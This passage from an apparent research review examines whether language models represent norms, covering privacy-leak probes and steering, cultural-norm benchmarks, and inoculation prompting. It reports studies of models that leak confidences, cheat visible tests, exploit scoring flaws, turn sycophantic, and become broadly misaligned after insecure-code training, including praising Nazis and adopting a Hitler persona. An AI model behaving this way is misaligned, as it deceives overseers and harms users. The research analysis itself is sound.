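Wang and colleagues also varied one parameter at a time. For each of three parameters (information type, recipient and transmission principle), they created 100 situations with five versions each. In one situation, somebody asks a coworker about Jordan's chronic illness, and the person asking is a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. For each parameter, the researchers found the four-dimensional subspace of the activation space that best separated its five values. A classifier could identify the recipient almost perfectly from the recipient subspace, but did little better than the 20% expected from guessing when it used the subspaces for the other two parameters.

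They take this as evidence that models represent privacy norms with the structure the theory describes. But the recipient and the type of information are inputs to n, and a model could encode every input without computing whether the flow is permitted. In the example about Jordan, Jordan has given explicit permission to share the information, so telling the journalist is arguably as acceptable as telling the specialist. A state that distinguishes the journalist from the specialist tracks who is asking, which the prompt states outright.

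The near-perfect scores may also be partly due to the method. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so a classifier can separate 500 examples under almost any labelling. The researchers cross-validated the final classifier but apparently not the step that found the four dimensions. Repeating the procedure with random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, would show how much the method contributes to the scores.

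The matched pairs come closer to testing for n, because their labels are verdicts. However, each pair changes both the recipient and the transmission principle, so a probe could succeed by detecting only the context (professional setting or social occasion).

### Judging a leak and leaking

To test how the models behave, Wang and colleagues wrote 200 role-plays, half of which permit sharing. In one, the model plays Cameron, whose colleague Alex has told him in confidence about an eating disorder. At a team lunch, Kendall asks whether everything is okay with Alex. Llama-3.1-8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of the role-plays, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The four models leaked private information in 24% to 39% of 270 ConfAIde scenarios. Wang and colleagues call this a "privacy awareness gap", because the models encode the norm and still violate it.

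The size of the gap is uncertain. If only half of the role-plays forbid sharing, at most 50% can contain leaks, but Llama-2's leak rate was 52%, and 88% in one later experiment. Either the judge counted some permitted sharing as leaks, or the rate doesn't cover all 200 role-plays.

A bigger problem is that the probe and the leak come from different prompts. The probe reads the activation after a request for a verdict, when the next word will probably be "acceptable" or "unacceptable". When Kendall asks about Alex, nobody has requested a verdict. The model may not compute one, or it may compute "unacceptable" without any effect on its reply. Only the second case would be a missing link between verdict and reply, which could explain some invented references. Applying the trained probe to the activations just before each leak would help distinguish the two cases. Some leaks may also be characterisation,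 since the model is prompted to write Cameron's reply and may be portraying Cameron as a gossip.

Other behavioural evidence confirms that models handle norms differently when asked for a judgement than when they act. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) compares models' answers to questions about privacy norms with their behaviour as agents that can use tools. Qwen3-VL-30B did well on the questions, but as an agent it leaked images in over 90% of the cases where sharing any image was a violation. GPT-5 leaked substantially less, though still often.

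The five parameters may also leave out part of the context. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing other agents do so. It interprets this as a shift in what the agents treat as appropriate, although imitation alone would have the same effect.

### Steering towards discretion

Wang and colleagues then tried to close the gap by steering. They took the main direction of variation for each of the three parameters and added all three to the residual stream:

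h′ = h + α(v_type + v_recipient + v_principle)

With α = 1, Llama's leakage in the role-plays fell from 42.5% to either 5% or 0.5%. The paper gives both figures, but only 0.5% matches its reported reduction of 98.8%. The results for the separate directions make this success hard to interpret. The third column below comes from a rerun in which the researchers extracted directions for all five parameters.

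| Direction added to Llama-3.1-8B | Leakage on ConfAIde, α = 0.5 | Leakage in role-plays, α = 1 | Leakage in role-plays, rerun, α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.1% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Information type | 58.5% | 23.0% | 50.0% |
| Recipient | 62.6% | 18.5% | 53.0% |
| Transmission principle | 53.3% | 27.5% | 49.5% |
| All directions | 2.6% | 5% or 0.5% | 16.0% |

Adding the recipient direction more than halved leaks in the role-plays but more than doubled them on ConfAIde, and in the rerun it increased leaks even in the same role-plays. If the direction meant something like "this person may not know", adding it should reduce leaks everywhere. Wang and colleagues blame noise from the two additional directions, but that can't explain the runs that added only one direction. The new examples, or a different choice of layers, must have changed the effect. A principal component also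 has no natural sign, and a list of five recipients has no obvious "forbidden" end, so which way such a direction pushes may be partly arbitrary.

Steering with the linear probe's direction tests more directly whether the model uses the verdict. Pushing Llama towards "unacceptable" with α = 1 cut leakage in the role-plays to 21.5%. On ConfAIde, steering in the same direction with α = 0.5 nearly doubled leakage, to 47.4%. So a direction that predicts the verdict well on ConfAIde doesn't reliably reduce leakage there.

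Combined steering also damages the model. On 200 instructions unrelated to privacy, GPT-4o-mini rated the original Llama's answers 4.58 out of 5 for helpfulness and 4.76 for coherence. Under combined steering with α = 1, both ratings fell to 1.00, the lowest possible. Damage this severe could by itself stop the model from telling Kendall about Alex. Yet the judge rated 90% of the steered role-play answers appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with this damage.

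Damage can't fully explain the differences in leakage, though. Combined steering with α = 0.5 and the probe's direction with α = 1 reduced coherence about equally, to 2.53 and 2.40, but leakage on ConfAIde was 2.6% with combined steering and 21.9% with the probe's direction. The three directions may therefore have some specific effect on disclosure. Wang and colleagues didn't compare them with random directions of the same strength, which would have helped to measure that effect.

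### Telling a model the wrong custom

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) studies norms that the prompt itself can state, correctly or incorrectly. Its benchmark, CultureLens, contains 9,261 scenarios based on descriptions of 75 countries in the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs. A language model wrote the scenarios and the sentences that the researchers could add to them. For the birthday party in Indonesia, one sentence names the country, another correctly says that people don't open gifts immediately, and a third, the contradictory norm, says that they do. Some scenarios also have a sentence about a value, such as one about giving feedback in Thailand, where the sentence says that avoiding harm or offence to others is important.

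Three open models gave advice in their own words. Two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented custom, without seeing which sentences the prompt had included. The judges agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched.

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
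| Situation only | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Value | 64.3 | 60.8 | 75.1 |
| True norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and value | 75.9 | 77.8 | 88.8 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country, value and true norm | 93.2 | 91.8 | 98.1 |
| Country and contradictory norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

The rows with values cover only the 3,495 scenarios that have one, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

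When the prompt didn't name a country, the models' advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Arif and colleagues also measured how far naming a country moved the activation just before the answer. Naming the United States moved it least in all three models. The further a country's name moved the activation, the more the name tended to improve the advice. The models therefore seem to have something like a context label for the country, with the United States as the default.

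A contradictory norm made the advice worse than it was with no cultural information. When the models only had to choose between two options, they picked the documented custom 36.0%, 29.1% and 44.0% of the time, all below the 50% expected from guessing.

Stated norms had a large effect on the advice, which counts against the version of the label explanation in which a model has only a fixed habit for each country. But a model could produce these results by copying the behaviour described in the prompt. The values are better evidence against copying, since they don't name a behaviour. In the 2,208 scenarios where the sentence about the value shared no content words with the norm, adding that sentence to the country still improved the advice by 7 to 11 points.

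Following a contradictory norm is sometimes correct. When a journal's editors vote to allow invented sources, the rule really changes. A false sentence about Indonesian gifts misreports a custom, but a model could also take it as a premise, as if the question were about a family that does things differently. Qwen sometimes did this. In one answer, it described the usual Egyptian custom and then wrote that the prompt "explicitly overrides" it. Llama more often asserted the false custom as fact. It wrote that declining a second helping in Sweden is impolite, although it gave the opposite advice when the prompt named only the country.

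### How a stated norm reaches the answer

Arif and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict, before the model wrote its first word, whether the model would resist the contradictory norm by giving advice that still matched the documented custom. They compared this with a bag-of-words probe, which uses word counts from the prompt and nothing from inside the model.

| What the probe reads | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
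| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts | 0.652 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Activations, country only in the prompt | 0.622 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| Activations, contradictory norm only | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.844 |
| Activations, country and contradictory norm | 0.791 | 0.841 | 0.917 |

The numbers are AUROC scores, computed within each country so that the probe couldn't succeed by learning which countries have high rates of resistance. Something in how the models process the norm therefore predicts their behaviour better than the vocabulary does. Most of the improvement comes from the norm, and some comes from the country. But the probe predicts what a model will do, so its success doesn't show that the activations encode what the country's custom requires.

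To find how the norm influences the answer, the researchers left it in the prompt but blocked attention to its tokens from every position after the user's message. In Llama, resistance rose from 18.0% to 58.0%, almost the same as the 58.8% of answers that matched when the prompt never stated a norm. In Gemma, it rose from 14.2% to 66.5%, compared with 68.0% when no norm was stated. Blocking attention to the country, or to an equally long part of the scenario, changed little.

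The norm takes effect mainly in a few middle layers. Blocking it only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 produced 73% of the full effect, and blocking it only in layers 18 to 23 of Gemma's 48 produced 86%. Each layer's attention consists of many parallel units called heads. In Llama, eight of the 128 heads in those four layers accounted for nearly all of those layers' effect on the answers. In Gemma, eight selected heads accounted for only about a fifth, so the effect is spread across more heads.

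Most of Qwen's layers don't use a form of attention that the researchers could block, so they replaced the activations at the norm's tokens with an average taken from the scenario. Doing this before layer 24 raised resistance from 47.0% to 76.5%.

Blocking the norm helped mostly in scenarios where Llama's advice already matched the custom when the prompt named only the country. In those scenarios, blocking raised resistance from 25.5% to 88.9%, compared with a rise from 7.3% to 13.9% in the others. Arif and colleagues conclude that the correct answer was available throughout and that the stated norm overrode it.

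The first half of this conclusion needs more evidence. The experiment shows that a model can produce the right answer once it can't read the norm, but the model might retrieve that answer only then. When it follows the false norm, its activations may not contain the true custom. The best evidence that they sometimes do comes from Qwen's text. In 5 of 15 sampled answers that followed a contradictory norm, Qwen described the real custom first.

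### Norms that are true and norms that are false

Arif and colleagues repeated the replacement experiment at different depths and found that true and contradictory norms take effect at nearly the same layers. They also trained probes to predict whether a model would follow a true norm, then tested them on contradictory norms. The AUROC was 0.742 for Llama, 0.787 for Gemma and 0.879 for Qwen. Probes that used only word counts scored slightly below 0.5 on the same test. The models seem to have an internal signal for following a stated norm, partly shared between true and contradictory norms. Word counts alone don't appear to explain it.

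The models do register some difference, though. If n is a stated norm, the researchers define

I(n) = h(country and n) − h(country) − h(n) + h(neither)

where each h is the activation just before the answer to a prompt containing that information. If a model simply added the effect of the country to the effect of the norm, I(n) would be zero, so I(n) measures how the model combines them. In early layers, it was almost identical for true and contradictory norms (cosine similarity of at least 0.96). By the middle layers, the similarity had fallen to about 0.7.

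Arif and colleagues used the average difference between the two as a direction for conflict and tested whether it predicted resistance. The AUROC was 0.575 for both Llama and Gemma, and 0.731 for Qwen. Qwen's higher score fits its behaviour. When a stated norm went against its previous answer, Qwen adopted the norm 85% of the time if it was true and 49% if it was false. Llama and Gemma adopted true norms about 85% of the time and false ones 74% to 77% of the time. So the models process true and false norms in much the same way at first but respond to them differently, especially Qwen.

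The presentation of a contradictory norm had a large effect on whether models resisted it, even though the sentence stating it stayed the same:

| Presentation | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributed to a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Stated plainly, after the country | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| Attributed to something the user heard | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
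| Stated plainly, before the country | 38.8% | 43.5% | 80.5% |
| Stated plainly, then questioned by the user | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Some of this is sensible, since a traveller who vaguely remembers one custom and reads another in a guidebook would probably trust the guidebook. Word order could also matter for a good reason, because a sentence about gifts reads more like a claim about Indonesia when it follows the word "Indonesia". But models also rely on retrieved documents, which look authoritative even when they contain errors.

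Fine-tuning can change how much weight a model gives to a stated norm. Training Llama only on correct advice for each country improved its advice but lowered its resistance from 17.3% to 5.7%. When the training data also included false norms with corrections, resistance rose to 85.4%, and to 85.9% for countries not in the training data. The conflict direction also separated contradictory norms from true ones more accurately, with its AUROC rising from 0.69 to 0.95.

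The training that produced this improvement also made Llama's advice match the custom less often when the prompt stated a true norm, with the rate falling from 93.3% to 86.9%. Arif and colleagues report that this kind of training also makes models less likely to follow a genuine request, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on. Such a request changes what the guest should do even if the custom stays the same. The training may therefore have taught the models to reject departures from custom without teaching them when a departure is legitimate.

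### Knowledge that doesn't govern behaviour

Both studies found models that could give the right answer under one prompt but failed to act on it under another. CultureLens also found a gap between recognizing a custom and following it, similar to the gap between judging a leak and leaking. When the prompt named only the country, Llama's free advice matched the custom in only 64.7% of the cases where it chose the right option from two. Some of those right choices must have been lucky guesses, so the true gap is smaller.

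The CultureLens study explains the failure better because its interventions act on the same prompts that produce the wrong answers. They show that the stated norm enters through attention in the middle layers and that removing it restores the answer the model would otherwise give. Wang and colleagues measured a verdict in one setting and leaks in another, so what outweighs discretion when Kendall asks about Alex remains unknown. However, they did look for an internal state that marks an information flow as appropriate or not, whereas Arif and colleagues never trained a probe to read the required behaviour itself.

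Better use of existing knowledge may not be enough for smaller models. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a nine-billion-parameter model write down the norms relevant to a question, then gave them to Qwen3.5-4B without retraining it. The share of Qwen3.5-4B's answers that reflected at least one expected norm rose from 52.4% to 76.8%. When it instead reasoned through the question before answering, the share rose only to 57.6%. This suggests that the smaller model often lacked the relevant norm, although its reasoning may also have failed to bring out norms it had learned.

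It is also unclear whether CultureLens measures norms in the strict sense. The Cultural Atlas describes common behaviour as well as expectations, and the benchmark includes both. According to one item, most people in Samoa point with their chin. Pointing with a finger there is therefore unusual, but the item doesn't show whether anyone would object.

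## Whether models separate what is permitted from what is usual

A model that tracked only what is usual would treat rare acts and forbidden ones alike. Researchers can test whether models separate what is permitted from what is usual by changing whether the same behaviour is acceptable, or by comparing a required behaviour with one that is common but optional.

### Learning a rule from silence

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, built a small community of language models whose rules were unlikely to appear in any training text. They wrote 48 rules and tested each one separately. Some concerned format, such as including a smiley or writing exactly three paragraphs. Others required made-up words, such as starting every answer with "gramblix" or replacing "and" with "drendal". The rules are deliberately arbitrary. Human groups also enforce many rules that make no material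 difference to anyone, such as dress codes.

Two copies of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, discuss difficult multiple-choice questions and always follow the rule. A newcomer, the small open model Gemma-3 4B, joins them without being told the rule. If the newcomer's message follows the rule, the others share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. If it doesn't, they reply "No response." They never explain what was wrong, as people often shun someone without giving a reason.

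When the newcomer had only a record of the last ten debates to go on, its accuracy stayed below 0.3. Even a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, mostly failed to follow the rules in this condition. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a separate component, which they call a normative module, that edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four designs:

| Module | What it does |
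| --- | --- |
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the draft to resemble messages from established members |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the rule behind such messages, then rewrites the draft to fit |
| Contrastive | Compares accepted messages with the newcomer's rejected ones |
| Theory of Mind | Keeps track of what each member seems to believe and enforce |

Direct Edit did best, following the rule 61% of the time on average, although it does not involve identifying the rule. Infer + Edit followed the rule 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5-nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Imitating the members worked far better for the weaker models than trying to state what the members required.

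Some failures probably occurred because a model knew the rule but couldn't carry it out. For example, it could know that "true" must appear exactly twice and still lose count. Across modules and models, messages met exact-count rules 17% of the time and minimum-count rules 42% of the time. Poor execution explains other results less well. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time but the rule to begin with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. A model that had worked out that messages must begin with a certain word should do about equally well on both.

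### Copying habits along with the rule

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established members personal habits. The rule might require a smiley, for example, while one member also writes in lower case and another uses a lot of exclamation marks. Nobody shuns a newcomer for leaving these habits out. The difference between a rule and a habit b is therefore

D(b) = P(no response | b left out) − P(no response | b included)

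If the newcomer's message is otherwise acceptable, D is 1 for the rule and 0 for a habit, no matter how often the members show the habit.

The newcomers copied both the rule and the habits. The better a module followed the rule, the more habits it tended to copy, and many modules reproduced the habits more often than the rule. In one case the rule required only a certain symbol, but the module's description of the rule listed the symbol, a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as requirements, and gave a purpose for each, such as marking secondary points in lists.

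Direct Edit and Infer + Edit had little chance of avoiding this mistake, because they work only from examples of acceptable messages. Those examples could show that one member does without another's habit, but not which omissions lead to silence. The two modules that do use this evidence copied somewhat less, though still a lot. Copying everything can also be sensible. A newcomer who isn't sure what matters should include a triangle if adding it has no downside and being excluded would be very harmful.

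Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and told it about the limit. They also gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening every answer with a Shakespearean sonnet, so that copying them would leave less room for the answer. A newcomer that could tell the habits from the rule would drop the sonnet and keep the smiley. But accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply with nearly all modules and models. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model tested as a module, lost more than half of its performance on each measure.

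Wynn and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the models kept copying. This evidence is indirect because a 200-word limit also leaves less room for reasoning, and long-winded examples might cause a drop even in a model that wasn't copying them. A run with the limit but without the long-winded habits in the examples would show how much of the drop comes from the limit alone.

Children also copy pointless actions, often because they think a rule requires them. But in a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, which Wynn and colleagues cite, preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a drawback. The contrast with the models is suggestive, but the children and the models did different tasks. Children can also see an adult's face and movements, whereas the newcomer saw only text and had to learn from a two-word refusal.

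The experiment was also limited to a small newcomer model, though the modules used larger ones, and to one set of questions and one kind of sanction. Nobody has a reason to care about its rules, so a model can't work out a rule like "gramblix" the way it may be able to work out that an invented reference would mislead a reader. The failure therefore concerns learning an unfamiliar norm from other agents' reactions. A model could fail in this community and still have learned the citation norm from the many referees and examiners who stated it in its training text.

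### The same code, with and without a reason

Researchers can also use training to change whether a behaviour is acceptable while keeping the behaviour itself the same. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes without warning the user. The bad behaviour spread to unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment, and the models praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of a standard set of questions after this training.

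Betley and colleagues also trained models on a control set with the same insecure code, but in which users asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what vulnerable code looks like. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explains the assistant's behaviour without implying malice.

The result invites an argument about norms:

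1. The assistant writes the same code in both sets.
2. Only in the control set is the code acceptable, because a teacher asked for it.
3. Only the other set makes the model misbehave elsewhere.
4. So the model's training was affected by whether the code was acceptable, as well as by the code itself.

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea on purpose. Before fine-tuning a model on flawed examples, developers add an instruction to the prompts that asks for the flaw or describes it, and they leave the instruction out when the model is in use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that cheat by producing only the answer needed to pass a visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that works on the provided test and fails on everything else, the model cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than a model trained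 on the same programs without that request.

Anthropic has used the technique in realistic training. In a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, models learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, and then became misaligned more broadly. Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the models during training that such exploits were acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%.

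### Permission or lack of surprise

A teacher's request makes insecure code acceptable, but it also makes it predictable. That gives a rival explanation, on which the model learns less from the code because the code surprises it less. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers. If the prompt has already made an answer likely, little remains to be raised, so training changes the model less. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures the effect of an added instruction s on an answer y by

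A = log π₀(y | x, C_s) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this training, x is the user's request, C₀ is a neutral context and C_s is the same context with the instruction.

Suppose y is a single token that the model writes 1% of the time in the neutral context and 50% of the time with the instruction. A is then log 50, or about 3.9. If p is the token's probability, the push on its score in standard fine-tuning is proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.99 to 0.50. This calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone has permitted the answer.

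The two explanations make different predictions when a prompt makes a behaviour likely without permitting it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested several prompts of this sort. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. That sentence leads a reader to expect bad code, but it doesn't make the code acceptable. A longer prompt that only described the assistant's code as often containing a subtle error also worked. A placebo with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string. The effect therefore depends on the prompt's content, but the prompt doesn't have to give permission.

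In a cleaner test, Tan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to write in capitals when its prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals. When these training prompts included "You are Bob", the model learned to write in capitals but learned much less of the Spanish. The reduction was about as large as when the prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, even though "You are Bob" only predicted Spanish and gave no permission to use it. "You are Alice" also reduced how much the model learned to write in capitals, but the effect was weaker, and the researchers don't know why.

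Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each candidate instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training, and compared this with how well the instruction protected the model from learning it. The correlation was 0.57 for cheating on tests in the Mixtral model, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. These results support the explanation based on surprise, since training has less to change when the instruction already makes the behaviour more likely.

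Other results fit it less well. None of the instructions made the original Qwen-2 model cheat, yet they protected it during training. They may have raised the probability of cheating too little to show up in the sampled answers, but settling this would require measuring the probabilities. The sycophancy experiment is harder to explain. Its training examples praised users for correct solutions to mathematics problems, which risked teaching the model to praise wrong solutions too. Most prompts stating that the user's solution was correct reduced this sycophancy, but most prompts asking for praise did not. Three instructions produced a lot of sycophancy before training but gave little protection against learning it.

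That pattern is closer to what the norm explanation predicts. If the solution is correct, agreeing with the user is right, while a request for praise leaves open whether the user deserves it. But the evidence is fragile. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave", although both give the model the same reason to agree. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* also reports that the technique rarely led models to correct the user's mistake on a rebuilt version of this task designed to rule out shortcuts.

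Someone involved in the project has since come to doubt the permission account. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, this person says the original theory was that the prompt brings the instructions into line with the behaviour that training rewards. The person now suggests that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training does not strengthen a cheating character. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives this view some support. It replaces the prompt with a small set of extra weights that carry the unwanted trait during training but do not describe the situation, and this seems to work better than a prompt in many cases. The paper also reports that prompts naming a bad trait often failed to produce it, perhaps because the models refused.

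On balance, the surprise explanation has better support, because prompts that permit nothing can have the same effect. But the two explanations can overlap. An assistant may assign a low probability to unrequested insecure code because it represents a norm against writing it. A teacher's request would then make the code less surprising by permitting it. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare prompts that make the insecure code equally probable, one where the user asks for it and one where the user forbids it. If only predictability matters, both prompts should protect the model equally well. None of these studies made that comparison.

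### Unusual but harmless

Tan and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model they trained to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for recorder solos played out of tune. These tastes are unusual, but no norm seems to forbid them. After this training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which it did not do after training on popular tastes.

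This is a problem for the argument from insecure code, because if strange tastes can have the same kind of effect as harmful code, departing from what is usual may be enough to cause it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model interprets the examples as malicious anyway, and the prompt about a malicious assistant did reduce the effect. But a model that interprets odd tastes as malicious does not separate the forbidden from the unusual very well. Perhaps it has a single internal contrast between a conventional, helpful assistant and everything else. Such a contrast would usually look like respect for norms, because helpful assistants usually follow them.

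### What brings the behaviour back

If a model had learned that insecure code is acceptable when a teacher asks for it, it should still answer a teacher's questions about other subjects normally. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when they put the same questions in a request for class materials and noted that the purpose was legitimate. One model, asked about gender roles in this way, wrote that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either kind of prompt.

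The training data presented insecure code as permitted, but nothing in it made bigotry acceptable in a classroom. The model seems to have learned a looser connection between teaching and bad behaviour, as one would expect if it had learned what is usual in a context rather than what is permitted there. But the result depends on the model. GPT-4o, trained in the same way, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the educational prompt.

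Prompts that forbid a behaviour can also bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on innocent-looking personal questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without an added instruction during training, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those examples. When the researchers added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, seven of ten models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. Putting that sentence back into the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%.

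The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the Hitler character back, though to a lesser degree. If a model treated the protective sentence as permission, it should become less likely to play Hitler when a prompt withdraws that permission. These models instead behaved as they would if they were reacting to the words "unexpected characters". Such reversals may not be typical, because the rates varied widely between training runs, and with a different protective sentence only very similar prompts brought the character back.

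Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, explain such results by what they call conditionalization. If the same sentence accompanies every training example, a model can learn to show the trained behaviour only when that sentence is present, whatever it means. Even arbitrary sentences can have this effect. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Rewording the sentence from example to example isn't a complete remedy, because they found that it often weakens the protection too.

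Conditionalization can't fully explain the protection either. Tan and colleagues' placebo was also a fixed sentence, and it gave no protection. Their protected models still wrote insecure code without the protective sentence, so what they learned in training was not simply conditional on it. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong protective prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models, and part of the protection remained when the prompt was present during testing. If the models had only learned to misbehave when given the prompt, including it should have brought the misalignment back in full.

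Some evidence suggests that the return of suppressed behaviour is triggered more by a state inside the model than by the wording of the prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by their effect on the model's activations just before it answers. Suppressed behaviour returned most strongly when those activations resembled the ones from training, and this resemblance was a better predictor than similarity of wording or meaning. The finding is a correlation from two Qwen models and two behaviours. It is consistent with the model using a context label, since different words could put the model into the same state. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), developers marked the harmful training examples with an invented token that the model had learned to associate with quarantine. Prompts that mentioned a quarantine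 or a sandbox, but not the token, still affected how the model behaved after training.

Models may learn to separate contexts more accurately when their training examples include reasoning that explains the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that presented this as a game. With that prompt, 18.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 3.1% when the training examples included written reasoning, in which a model could note that the user wanted a wrong answer. Training on the same reasoning model's answers with the reasoning removed gave a rate of 6.3%, so the reasoning text itself accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement.

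Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers of five degrees of unfamiliarity. The more improbable the training answers were, the more misalignment returned with the prompt.

### Right but rare

In grammar, too, what is permitted differs from what is usual. A grammatical sentence can be very improbable, like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and a common slip can be ungrammatical. The probability of a whole sentence also depends on its length and vocabulary. If a model gives each word of a correct twenty-word sentence a probability of 0.1, the sentence has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A garbled five-word sentence with a probability of 0.01 per word has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which is ten billion times higher.

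In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models encode grammar separately from probability. They trained a linear probe to distinguish ordinary sentences from deliberately damaged copies. The probe also did better than the model's own probabilities on sentences whose grammaticality people had judged. Its scores correlated only weakly with those probabilities. Although the probe was trained only on English, it also outperformed probability on tests in many other languages.

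A probe trained on damaged sentences might learn only to detect the damage, but its success on human judgments and on other languages makes that less likely. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) argues that this kind of evidence is stronger than evidence from probabilities, provided that researchers rule out other properties that correlate with grammaticality. The result shows that a model's activations can carry information beyond a sentence's probability about whether the sentence meets a standard.

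This does not yet show that the model represents a norm. The probe could be detecting whether a sentence has a usual structure rather than a correct one. Grammatical patterns are very common even when particular sentences are rare, so a weak correlation with total probability does not rule this out. To tell which it detects, researchers would need a construction that people use constantly but still regard as a mistake.

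### The average and the ideal

*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that when models pick a number or example as an instance of a concept, their choices shift away from what is statistically likely and towards what some system of values treats as ideal. The shift also occurs with new concepts introduced only in the prompt, so it can't come entirely from remembered examples.

In simplified form, the proposal is

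answer = (1 − w) × average + w × ideal

Suppose a prompt describes an invented pastime on which people spend 40 hours a month, and suggests that 20 would be better. A model that tracked only what is usual would answer around 40. An answer of 35 is a quarter of the way from 40 to 20, so w is 0.25.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that models trained to follow instructions can state how often each outcome should occur but fail to produce the outcomes at those rates, and it traces the problem to post-training. A model's answers could therefore differ from the average for reasons unrelated to what is good. This weakens the evidence from such answers, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would move towards the ideal.

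An ideal also differs from a requirement. Spending 40 hours on the pastime may be worse than spending 20, but it breaks no rule. The study therefore supports a distinction between what is usual and what is good, and a model could make that distinction without representing what is permitted. The study also found that models' values didn't always match people's.

### The same examples under different written rules

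Examples of behaviour usually fit more than one rule, and a written statement could specify which rule is meant. Li, Wichers and colleagues tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on synthetic documents about the specification it is supposed to follow.

In a simple demonstration, two models learned from document sets with different specifications. One set explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordable goods, and the other explained them by support for America. Both models then received identical fine-tuning on the cheese preferences alone. Afterwards, each model extended its preferences to new subjects in line with its own specification. Because the fine-tuning was the same, the difference must have come from the reasons given in the documents.

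This comes closer to the norm explanation than the insecure code experiments do, because the documents change how the model generalizes from the same behaviour. But it doesn't show that the model treats the specification as a requirement. The documents may have led the model to associate those cheeses with affordability or with America, so that fine-tuning on the cheeses strengthened everything associated with them. A model could learn such an association without representing any obligation to act on it.

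*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) measures how well models follow a written rule without seeing examples of it. Some models were trained on a charter with seven clauses, and all were then fine-tuned on examples of five of them. All the models followed those five as fully as possible, even those not trained on the charter, so the examples were enough to teach them. For the other two clauses, training on the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-air and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.

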